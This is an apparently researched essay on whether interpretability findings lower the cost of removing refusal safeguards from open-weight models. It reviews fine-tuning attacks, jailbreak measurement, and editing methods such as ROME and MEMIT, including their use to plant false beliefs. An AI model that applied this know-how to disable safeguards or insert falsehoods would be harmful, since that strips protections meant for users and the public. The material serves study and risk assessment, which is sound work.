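# Interpretability-guided fine-tuning and the cost of removing safeguards from open-weight models

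## Open-weight models, their safeguards and the question of cost

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Developers usually build in safeguards against harmful help, most commonly by training the model to refuse certain kinds of requests. Anyone who has the parameters can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and this can remove the refusals. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, has begun to show which parts of a model produce which behaviour, and some practitioners use its findings to decide where to fine-tune. These findings might make safeguards cheaper to remove, though the practical difference may be small because removing them is already cheap.

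### What a downloaded model consists of

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters, also called weights, are numbers set during training and arranged in large tables, or matrices. Downloading a model means downloading these numbers. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, reports that gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, has 116.8 billion parameters in 36 layers and runs on a single 80 GB graphics processor. The smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on consumer devices with 16 GB of memory.

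A layer is one stage of the model's computation. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard design, in which each layer has an attention module and a feed-forward module (MLP). The attention module has four weight matrices and moves information between tokens, while the MLP has two and works on each token separately. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes for a token at a given layer. Activations change with every prompt, while the weights stay the same.

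The layers pass their results along through the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. If h₉ is that vector after layer nine, then

h₁₀ = h₉ + a₁₀ + m₁₀,

where a₁₀ and m₁₀ are what the attention and feed-forward modules of layer ten contribute. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine the next token. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, apply that last matrix early, to the residual stream after each layer in turn, and so read off how far the model leans towards the opening of a refusal or of an answer at each depth. A chat window gives no access to these vectors. Researchers who want to do this kind of work on a model need its weights, which is one of the main arguments for publishing them.

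### How a model learns to refuse

The first and longest phase of training, on an enormous body of text, yields a model that continues whatever it reads. Refusal comes later, and the simplest way to teach it is supervised fine-tuning: developers collect prompts, attach the replies they want, and adjust the weights until those replies become more probable. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) writes the quantity to minimise as a weighted sum:

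loss = α × (error on harmful prompts paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (error on harmless prompts paired with answers).

The coefficient α lies between 0 and 1. A high value makes the model safer but can make it less useful, because the model may also refuse harmless requests.

Commercial developers add further steps. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta first trained the model on supervised safety examples. It then trained a reward model, a second network that scores replies for safety, and used the scores for reinforcement learning. Finally, Meta generated replies with a safety instruction placed before the prompt and trained the model to give the same replies without the instruction. More recent models may also reason about a request before they answer it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b to do this.

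It takes little data to train a model to refuse harmful requests on a standard test. Guo and colleagues started with a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters that already refused most harmful requests. After they trained it on only 256 additional safety examples, it refused every request in their test set. They think this kind of training leaves the model's knowledge of harmful subjects intact and changes only what the model does with it. If they are right, removing the refusals exposes an ability the model never lost. Developers can also use a different sort of safeguard, filtering dangerous material out of the original training text so that there is less for a later user to uncover.

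### Why a release is final

A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can withdraw a harmful update. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which users were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

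The operator of a closed model can check who its customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts, but a developer cannot do this for a model running on someone else's machine. Separate filters that screen prompts and replies do not help much either, because a user who runs the model can leave them out. Open-weight models therefore depend mostly on safeguards inside the model, which users can tamper with. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so a defence can at best make removal onerous. If they are right, it is more useful to ask how much removing a safeguard costs, and what would raise or lower that cost, than whether it can be done.

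### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning changes every weight. The training program runs an example through the model, calculates which small change to each weight would make the desired reply more probable, makes those changes, and repeats. The program also has to keep running statistics for each weight it trains, which takes a lot of memory. Hu and colleagues put the requirement at 1.2 terabytes for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

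Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Take a weight matrix W₀ that turns an input x into an output h. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

h = W₀x + BAx.

The rank r, which the user sets to a small value, is the number of columns in B and rows in A. B starts as all zeros, so training begins from the original model. After training, the user can add BA to W₀ to get an ordinary model of the same size and speed as the original.

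Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Full fine-tuning then trains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the count for LoRA as the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs. At rank 16, LoRA therefore trains 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of the full fine-tuning count.

LoRA reduces the cost of fine-tuning by much less than it reduces the number of trained parameters, because every example still has to pass through the whole model. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of about 10,000, but memory use fell only to 350 gigabytes, and each processor processed about a third more text per second (43.1 tokens against 32.5). For any method that trains only a small part of a network, the share of weights trained is a poor guide to the cost.

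### What an attack success rate measures

To test whether a safeguard is gone, researchers send the model a list of harmful requests and have a judge mark each reply as an answer or a refusal. The judge may be a person, a keyword search or another language model. The attack success rate is the share of requests that the model answers, so a model that answers 60 of 200 requests has a rate of 30%.

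A reply can avoid refusing and still be worthless. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a safeguard through the prompt alone, on three open-weight models. One of them translated requests into languages with little training data. It succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that looked only for refusal phrases, and 2.7% of the time according to a judge that scored how specific and convincing the reply was. When they read 50 of the final replies from one model, 31 had merely translated the request back into English. The stricter judge followed a scoring rule from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*:

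score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. Souly and colleagues compared several automatic judges with human raters on 1,361 labelled replies. Phrase matching came out on average 0.48 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

A specific and convincing reply may still be wrong, and a judge without expert knowledge will not notice. To avoid this problem, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, made models refuse mathematics and biology questions whose correct answers they knew, broke the refusals by various means, and checked the answers. Some jailbreaks that reword the question reduced the model's accuracy by up to 92%, while removing the refusals by fine-tuning largely preserved it. The most reassuring finding about jailbreaks, that the answers they extract are often poor,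 therefore does not apply to people who can change the weights. Fine-tuning can still make answers worse, however. When Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on 100 harmless examples, its score on a broad test of knowledge dropped from 68.6% to 55.0%, whereas LoRA on the same examples left it at 68.2%.

The number of attempts also matters, because someone who runs the model at home can repeat a request as often as they like. If a model answers a given request one time in a hundred, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one answer in 90 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. Nguyen and colleagues put each of 50 unaltered requests 100 times to a small Llama 2 model with its safeguards intact. According to the stricter judge, half of the requests succeeded at least once.

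Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and the judge measures it accurately. They liken careless comparisons to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. They analyze only attacks through the prompt, but their warning surely applies to attacks that alter weights too, since one removal method can be called cheaper than another only if both achieve the same thing.

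### Deliberate removal and accidental loss

Fine-tuning can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, either deliberately or by accident. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested both cases in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measuring how many replies to harmful instructions received the worst of five harmfulness grades. For a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, the share was 0.3% before fine-tuning. Deliberate training on 100 harmful examples raised it to 80.0%. Starting again from the original model, a single pass through a popular collection of ordinary instructions raised it to 16.1%.

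Later work shows that this accidental weakening of safeguards depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. Guo and colleagues found that full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate of Llama 3.1 from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the rate was 2.4% after training on the same examples and rose to 44.8% with 5,000 examples. These figures count every reply judged unsafe, not only the worst grade, so they are not directly comparable with those of Qi and colleagues. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports that LoRA training on school mathematics problems weakened refusal in two models, though less than training on harmful data did.

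Accidental loss of a safeguard is easy to reverse if somebody notices it. Guo and colleagues needed ten safety examples to bring the rate back to zero after the 100-example run. Someone who wants the safeguard gone will not take that step, and may keep training if the first attempt falls short. A protective method that works for careless users may therefore fail against determined ones, and experiments on careless users are weak evidence about determined ones.

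The training data alone will not always show whether someone removed a model's safeguards deliberately or by accident. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies harmless examples constructed so that what the model learns from them carries over to harmful requests. The difference is the person's aim, and the argument about interpretability mainly concerns people who intend to remove safeguards.

### The argument in five premises

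The claim that interpretability makes safeguards cheaper to remove rests on five premises.

1. Analysis can find where a model produces a behaviour. This is localisation: finding the layers, weights or directions among the activations on which the behaviour depends. It takes more than finding a place where one can read the behaviour off, since a layer may carry a signal that nothing later uses.

2. Knowing the place makes the behaviour cheaper to change. One could restrict fine-tuning to the located parts (targeted fine-tuning), or calculate new values for selected weights without a normal training run (model editing). The obvious doubt is that ordinary fine-tuning already works out, for every weight, which way to move it, and so may find the right place unaided.

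3. Safeguards are concentrated enough for this to apply to them. A fact about one city might sit in a few layers while refusal draws on many. The answer may also vary with the training: *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares the internal mechanisms of refusal in models that learned it by imitation, by written reasoning and from pairs of better and worse replies.

4. The saving matters beside ordinary fine-tuning. The relevant figure is the marginal cost saving, which is what a method saves compared with the cheapest method already available. It can never exceed the price of that cheapest method, and for many models the price is low.

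5. Defenders cannot cancel the saving with the same knowledge. If an attacker can find the parts that carry refusal, so can the developer, who might protect them or spread the safeguard more widely before release.

The conclusion needs all five premises, and some of them conflict. When a safeguard is concentrated in a smaller part of the model, an attacker has less to change, but the developer also has less to protect. The cost of removing a safeguard includes computing time, training data, skill, and any ability the model loses in the process. A method that saved almost no computing time could still matter if it spared people from collecting data. The analysis also takes work, but only the first person has to do it, because every downloaded copy of a release has identical weights and a location that one researcher publishes is valid for all of them.

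## Locating a behaviour in a model and editing it there

Researchers have tested the first two premises, about finding a behaviour and changing it there, most closely on simple facts. "Where" has at least three meanings in this work: where in the network a researcher can read the information off, where restoring an activation brings the behaviour back, and where changing the weights changes the behaviour. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of more than 200 papers, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier reviews for often blurring the line between diagnosing a model and intervening in it. The fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle illustrates how these three locations can differ.

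### Reading a fact off the activations

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. To look for the location of the Space Needle, one could proceed like this:

1. Collect the names of several hundred landmarks, some in Seattle and the rest elsewhere.
2. Run each name through the model and save the residual stream at the last token of the name, after every layer.
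3. For each layer, fit a logistic regression that predicts from the saved vector h whether the landmark is in Seattle: p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)). The vector w and the number b are all that this step trains.
4. Test each classifier on landmarks that played no part in the training, including the Space Needle.

If the classifiers do no better than chance up to layer 5 and are nearly always right from layer 10 onwards, the information becomes readable somewhere between those layers. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Mechanistic Unlearning* on 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. They took the layers where the classifiers' accuracy climbed fastest to be the ones in which the model looks up an athlete's sport.

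A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. To find that out, one has to interfere with the activation.

### Restoring an activation

Activation patching means copying an activation from one run of a model into another and seeing whether the output changes. Causal tracing is a version of it that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed for facts. It takes three runs:

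1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the researcher saves all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "Space Needle", so that the model can no longer tell which landmark the sentence is about. In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, this cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.
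3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one token and one layer the researcher puts the clean activation back and lets the model carry on from there.

The result for that token and layer is

tracing effect = p(Seattle, with noise and one clean activation) − p(Seattle, with noise).

If restoring the activation raised the probability to 0.401, for instance, the effect would be 0.4. Repeating the last run for every token and layer gives a grid of effects.

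Meng, Bau and colleagues averaged such grids over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the output of a feed-forward module (MLP) at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoration in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, unsurprisingly, since the model is about to produce its answer there.

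The vector after layer 15 is the sum of what all the earlier layers added, so its importance does not show which modules are responsible. To narrow this down, the same researchers froze the MLP outputs at the subject's last token in their corrupted state. Restoring a clean vector in the lowest layers then lost its effect, which suggests that the effect depends on the MLPs in the layers above. They hypothesised that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve the properties of a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies the relevant property to the end of the sentence.

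### ROME

Tracing changes a model's activations but not its weights. To test whether the weights of a middle layer store the fact, Meng, Bau and colleagues tried to rewrite it there, so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. They called their method Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). They used tracing to choose the kind of module to edit, its approximate depth and the token at which to edit, but not to pick a layer for each fact. They conjectured that any MLP in the middle range could store any fact, and edited at one fixed layer per model. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the default is layer 6, based on tracing results averaged over many facts.

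ROME treats the MLP as a key-value store. The first of the module's two matrices helps produce a vector k, the key, which represents the subject. The second matrix, W, turns the key into a value v = Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. A single matrix can hold many such pairs approximately. An edit has three steps:

1. Find the key. Run the model on about 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the keys, which gives k*.
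2. Find the value. Search by gradient descent for an MLP output v* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it continues "Space Needle is a". No weights change at this stage.
3. Write the pair into the matrix:

W_new = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

The matrix C summarises the keys the layer normally handles, and the researchers estimated it from Wikipedia text. Λ is a column of numbers and (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ is a row, so their product is a matrix of rank one. The addition has the same form as a rank-one LoRA update, but it is calculated from a formula instead of learned through training.

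Multiplying the new matrix by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*, so the model now retrieves the new value. For any other key k, the output shifts by Λ × (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk. If keys had only two entries, C were the identity matrix and k* were (1, 0), the output for the key (0, 1) would stay the same, while the output for (0.6, 0.8) would shift by 60% of v* − Wk*. Subjects whose keys are similar to k* are therefore most at risk from an edit. Of all the matrices that map k* to v*, ROME's gives the smallest squared error on the stored pairs.

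The researchers tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements they wrote for the test. Across 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME made the false answer more probable than the true one in 100.0% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. On prompts about similar subjects, where the answers should not change, the true answer was still more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer also reached 100.0%, and 87.9% with rewording, but on similar subjects the true answer was more probable only 40.4% of the time. Fine-tuning could therefore already install the new answer, and ROME's advantage was that it did less damage to the model's other answers.

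They also tried edits at every layer. Edits around layer 18 generalised best to reworded prompts. This is close to the middle layers that tracing had identified, so on average the tracing and editing results seemed to agree.

### MEMIT

ROME changes one fact at a time, and thousands of edits in a row wreck the model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, solved this with a method called MEMIT, which calculates the update for a whole batch of facts at once and spreads it over several layers. For one layer the update is

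Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

The columns of K₁ are the keys of the new facts, R is the gap between the values the researcher wants and those the layer currently outputs, and C₀ stands for the old keys. ROME forces the new pair to fit exactly. MEMIT finds the best compromise between old and new pairs, and a setting controls how much weight the old pairs get.

Tracing mattered more here because it supplied the range of layers, which is 3 to 8 in GPT-J. The method starts at the lowest of these six layers and makes it contribute a sixth of the change needed at the highest. The next layer contributes a fifth of what remains, and so on, until the last one makes up the rest. Since changing one layer alters the activations in all later ones, the program recalculates them after every step.

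MEMIT raised GPT-J's accuracy on 10,000 real-world facts from 26.4% to 96.7%, and accuracy on reworded questions reached 89.7%. Fine-tuning with weight decay reached 69.6% on the original wording. Applying ROME 10,000 times in sequence left accuracy at 21.0% and reduced accuracy on unrelated facts from 27.0% to 0.9%.

The comparison between MEMIT and fine-tuning is good evidence that a calculated edit can work better than training for changing many facts. It is weaker evidence that knowing where to edit helped, because the two methods differ in how they compute the update as well as where they apply it. Separating these effects requires applying the same editing method at different locations.

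### Hase and colleagues on tracing and editing

Hase and colleagues did exactly that, one fact at a time. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, an edit should work better at the layers where the tracing effect for that fact is large. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact they traced the MLP layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and took the largest effect over all tokens as the score for a layer. They then measured how well ROME planted a false answer at nine different layers between 1 and 28. Their main measure of success was

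rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raised it from 0.02 to 0.51 would score 0.5.

At layer 6, the default for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where tracing located the fact. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. In regressions predicting the rewrite score, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and both together explained 94.8%. For many facts the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but editing the usual layers still worked.

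The test may have left tracing little to explain. ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so the poor results there probably account for much of the variance that the choice of layer explains. But Hase and colleagues found the same lack of connection when they scored edits on rewording and on damage to similar subjects, when they switched to GPT-2 XL or to another set of facts, and when they located facts by setting activations to zero. And if an edit succeeds at almost any layer, knowing the fact's precise location does little to help the person making the edit.

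They then gave tracing a better chance by changing the task. Besides planting a false answer, they tried:

- making the model give the answer it had given under noise;
- making the true answer less probable;
- making the true answer more probable;
- making the model give the true answer even when noise hid the subject.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of one layer or five on every editing task. Causal tracing never explained more than 3.2% of the variance in editing success beyond what the choice of layer did. It did best with fine-tuning on a task that resembles the tracing experiment itself. It was of almost no use for making an existing answer less probable, which is the closest of these tasks to removing a safeguard.

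*Does Localization Inform Editing?* suggests that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing looks for where a representation carries a fact while the model processes a sentence, and editing looks for where a change best alters what the model says. These places could plausibly differ because a large addition to the residual stream in one layer may override what several others supplied. In the paper's words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The paper acknowledges that this would be surprising, because swapping a model's layers around badly damages it.

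Hase and colleagues still see some use in tracing. It helped show that MLPs and the subject's last token are important, and ROME works better when applied at that token. They also warn that they tested only short factual prompts in English and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### Choosing a layer without tracing

Later results are fairly consistent with this. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring and editing facts, traced the same fact under different wordings. Tracing placed the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the sentence, and the fact of where the Space Needle is at layer 14 or 18. If the wording of a prompt can shift the result by eight layers, tracing cannot reliably identify a single layer to edit.

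There is still a good layer to edit, and which one it is seems to depend mainly on the model. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tried edits at every layer of three models with up to 12 billion parameters. They compared the best layer for each fact with the best fixed layer for a whole set of facts. On one set of questions, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 scored 96.7% with the fixed layer and 96.9% with individually chosen layers. The gap was wider for biographical facts in Gemma 3, at 85.4% with the fixed layer and 93.0% with individually chosen layers. They could also find a good fixed layer using a tenth of the data and then use it for the rest. Someone who wants to edit a model can therefore search for a workable layer once, by trial and error, without a theory of what that layer does.

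How much this search gains varies. On GPT-2 XL, edits at randomly chosen layers scored 85.4%, against 98.5% at a well-chosen one, but on Llama 2 the figures were 95.8% and 96.3%. To choose the layer, Datta and colleagues used gradients, which indicate how each weight would have to move to make an answer more probable. For each layer L they computed

score(L) = sum over facts of (gradient for the old answer) · (gradient for the new answer),

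using only the weights in that layer, and took the layer with the highest score. On GPT-2 XL, edits at these layers came out about 2% better overall than edits at layers chosen by tracing, which in turn beat random layers. The gradient method was also 30 to 60 times faster than trying every layer, while tracing sometimes took as long as trying them all. Fine-tuning works from gradients too. This lends some support to the doubt that ordinary training may find the right place unaided.

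Many researchers still use tracing to choose layers, and it can help a little. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits succeeded 95.2% of the time at traced layers and 94.8% at the last three layers, although the gap was about four points on a finer test of generalisation. Further training may also change the traced location. In *Moir* (2026), an editing method, tracing a Qwen3 model before and after instruction tuning showed that the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14.

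### Localisation and how long an edit lasts

So far the measure of success has been whether the model gives the new answer. Guo, Syed and colleagues argue that this measure misses the main benefit of localisation, which is that an edit in the right place is harder to undo. They also think that tracing finds the wrong place. Tracing ranks components by their effect on the final answer, so it tends to favour those that turn a stored fact into words. An edit there may block one route to the fact but leave the fact in the model. They used probes to find the earlier MLP layers where the model looks the fact up, and proposed editing those instead.

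To compare the two methods, they edited three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to associate 16 or 64 athletes with the wrong sport. They fine-tuned only the components that each method selected, with the same number of trainable weights for both. On multiple-choice questions about the athletes, the model gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often after lookup-layer edits than after the alternatives. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after tracing-guided edits, and about 20% after lookup-layer edits. Probes also showed that the early layers still represented the true sport almost perfectly after tracing-guided edits.

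Guo, Syed and colleagues partly answer Hase and colleagues. They confirm that edits guided by tracing are often no better than edits to the whole model, but add that another kind of localisation does help. Their evidence for this is limited. Retraining revealed a difference between the methods in only one of their tasks, because in the others the facts were too easy or too hard to recover, and most methods did about equally well when every athlete in a sport was reassigned at once instead of a chosen few.

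Follow-up work has mostly concerned unlearning, which means training a model to lose particular knowledge. Researchers normally have no independent way of knowing where a model stores something, so they cannot tell whether a method has found the wrong location or whether finding the right one doesn't help. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing where the knowledge was stored. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, divided into six groups, and let the data for each group change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then measured how accurately three unlearning methods targeted the right weights, on a scale where 0.5 is indiscriminate and 1 is perfect. In the smaller model, with email addresses as the target, the best method scored 0.515, while a simple method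 that was given the true locations scored 0.915.

The method that scored 0.515 still suppressed the email addresses almost as well as the one with the true locations. The difference appeared only when the researchers trained the models further on other people's details and asked about each forgotten person 200 times. The method with the true locations then leaked the fewest addresses. The two methods were equally resistant for numerical details such as phone numbers, so knowing exactly where the information was stored did not always make the erasure more durable. Boglioni and colleagues also note that an ordinary model may not store knowledge in such well-defined places.

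Other tests of localised unlearning disagree. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, question whether restricting training to the located weights is what makes unlearning work. In *Where Identity Lives* (2026), which deals with models that also process images, the restriction clearly helped. Training only the top-ranked MLP layers removed a person's identity and kept other knowledge, whereas training random layers removed the identity only by ruining that other knowledge. Tracing also showed a strong peak in the attention modules, but training those barely removed anything. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports that the model matters too, since three unlearning algorithms all did less collateral damage in models that kept different pieces of knowledge more separate.

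A developer who removes dangerous knowledge from a model before release needs the removal to survive further training by other people. Someone who disables refusal in a private copy only needs to change the model's output, because nobody is trying to restore the refusal. So far, the clearest benefit of precise localisation is that it makes edits more durable, which is the benefit attackers need least.

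### Planting falsehoods and tracing edits

Every CounterFact edit plants a false statement, so ROME's results show that a person with the weights can make a model output a chosen falsehood, even when the prompt is reworded, with little visible damage to the model. Meng, Bau and colleagues warned that people could abuse direct editing to add misinformation or bias. The benchmark falsehoods are harmless, though, and success in changing a landmark's location does not guarantee success in adding a body of propaganda or dangerous advice.

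*CounterMoral* (2026) comes closer to harmful content by testing edits to moral judgements in GPT-2 XL. For ROME, the researchers used a software library's default layer and skipped causal tracing. This is probably typical of how localisation contributes to misuse. Early interpretability work suggested a type of module and a rough depth, later users adopted these as defaults, and exactly where a model keeps a given belief hardly affected the outcome. Hase and colleagues still think interpretability will probably improve editing eventually, and they accept that any improvement could also help people insert harmful beliefs.

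The same mathematics can help detect an edit. ROME adds a rank-one matrix, which is an unusual pattern, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to use it to identify the edited layer. The altered weights can also reveal which relation the edit changed, such as something's location. Detection protects people who download a modified model without knowing its history, but it doesn't stop someone from deliberately editing a model and running it at home.

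### From one fact to a general behaviour

These results are hard to transfer to refusal. ROME gets the key it needs from the name of a fact's subject, such as the Space Needle. Harmful requests have no common subject and can take almost any wording, so no single key covers them. The aims also conflict. A good factual edit changes one answer and leaves similar ones alone, and ROME's formula is designed to do this, but someone disabling refusal wants the change to apply to every request the model would have refused.

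Knowledge of general rules also seems to spread over more of the network. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to rules that a model can state as a formula, describe in words or apply to an instance. In GPT-J, the causal effect peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions and in layers 13 to 15 for instances, so editing a rule meant changing both groups of layers.

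However, disabling refusal may be easier in one respect. ROME has to construct a value that encodes "Paris", whereas removing refusal requires no new content if the harmful knowledge is still in the model.

The most relevant experiment on a general behaviour is in Wang and Veitch (2025), *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, which studied truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention modules. Following earlier work, they used probes to find the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. They then added a fixed vector, calculated from the difference between the average activations for true and false answers, to the output of those heads. The model became more truthful, while the same treatment at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standards, this would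 be strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the 16 heads the probes found.

They then replaced the fixed vector with a change optimized by training at the same heads. This worked far better, about as well as training all the attention layers. But it often worked just as well at the 16 random heads. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were each enough, and none of the five had stood out in the probing.

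Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit is weak evidence of where a behaviour is located in a model. The location of the edit mattered a great deal when they applied a simple, precomputed change, but hardly at all when they trained the change. If refusal behaves like truthfulness, the behaviour they studied, knowing where to edit would help little with fine-tuning, and interpretability could lower the cost of removing safeguards only through methods that skip training.

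## Fine-tuning only selected parts of a model

Wang and Veitch tested one behaviour in one model. Much more evidence on whether location matters comes from ordinary fine-tuning, which aims to teach a model skills such as mathematics or programming with little compute and without damaging what it already knows. This work usually starts from surgical fine-tuning, a 2022 proposal to retrain only some of a network's layers, chosen according to how the new data differ from the old. If developers can choose those layers well by analysing the model's internals, the second premise holds at least for changes that developers want.

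Training eight layers instead of 32 may protect the model's other abilities because fewer layers change, regardless of which ones they are. To find out whether the interpretability analysis helped, researchers therefore have to compare the eight layers it selected with eight picked at random.

### How researchers choose the layers

Most methods give each layer a score and train the layers that score highest. A common score is the size of the gradient. Pang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Adapt Matters*, calculate it for layer l as

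I(l) = average of (∂ log p(wanted reply) / ∂w)²,

where the average runs over training examples and over all weights w in the layer. A high value means that small changes to the layer would strongly affect how probable the wanted replies are. *Aletheia* (2026), which presents another gradient-based method, reports that in most models half of the layers account for more than 80% of the total gradient.

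Gradients take extra computation, so Pang and colleagues looked for a cheaper substitute. They compare the residual stream before and after each layer:

s(l) = (h₍l−1₎ · h₍l₎) / (|h₍l−1₎| |h₍l₎|).

The value of s is 1 if a layer leaves the vector's direction unchanged, and about 0.71 if it turns (1, 0) into (1, 1). Across four models and two tasks, the rank correlation between s and the gradient score was between −0.76 and −0.91, so the layers that turn the vector most tend to have the largest gradients. Pang and colleagues train only the layers where s is below a threshold.

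Other researchers use probing or patching, as in the work on facts. Zhang and colleagues sort localisation methods into six groups. Researchers do not agree on which of them suits fine-tuning.

Researchers also disagree about whether to train or freeze the layers in which a model carries out a task. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, found these layers mostly in the deeper half of the model and concluded that one should freeze them and train the others. They continued training a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on Chinese text. On a Chinese exam, the model scored 29.4% when they trained the shallow half, 26.6% when they trained everything and 25.4% when they trained the deep half. These results support the rule only weakly, because guessing among the exam's four answers per question would give about 25%, and they did not train a random half of the layers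 for comparison.

### Chosen layers against random layers

The clearest benefit of training fewer layers is that the model forgets less. Pang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mathematics or programming and then tested their common sense. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, LoRA on every layer raised the average mathematics score from 55.0% to 65.8% but lowered the common-sense score from 59.1% to 43.8%. LoRA on only the selected layers gave 66.9% in mathematics and 58.1% in common sense. It also did better than two methods that train every layer but penalise large changes to the weights. These comparisons do not separate the effect of choosing the right layers from the effect of training fewer of them.

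Four other papers from 2026 help separate them. *Beyond Static Snapshots* (2026) describes a system for training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on scheduling problems. By default, the system trains the eight layers that probing ranks highest. Training eight random layers worked equally well, and the paper concludes that at this scale the location of the LoRA matrices matters little compared with their rank and the training signal.

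*Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) reports a more favourable result for path patching, a version of activation patching that follows an effect along particular connections between components. The experiment trained between 4 and 36 layers of a 36-layer model on Chinese instructions and measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. Training 12 layers selected by path patching gave 25.0% lower perplexity than training 12 random layers, the largest advantage over random selection at any number of layers. Perplexity was also 12.4% lower than with the first 12 layers and 17.8% lower than with the last 12.

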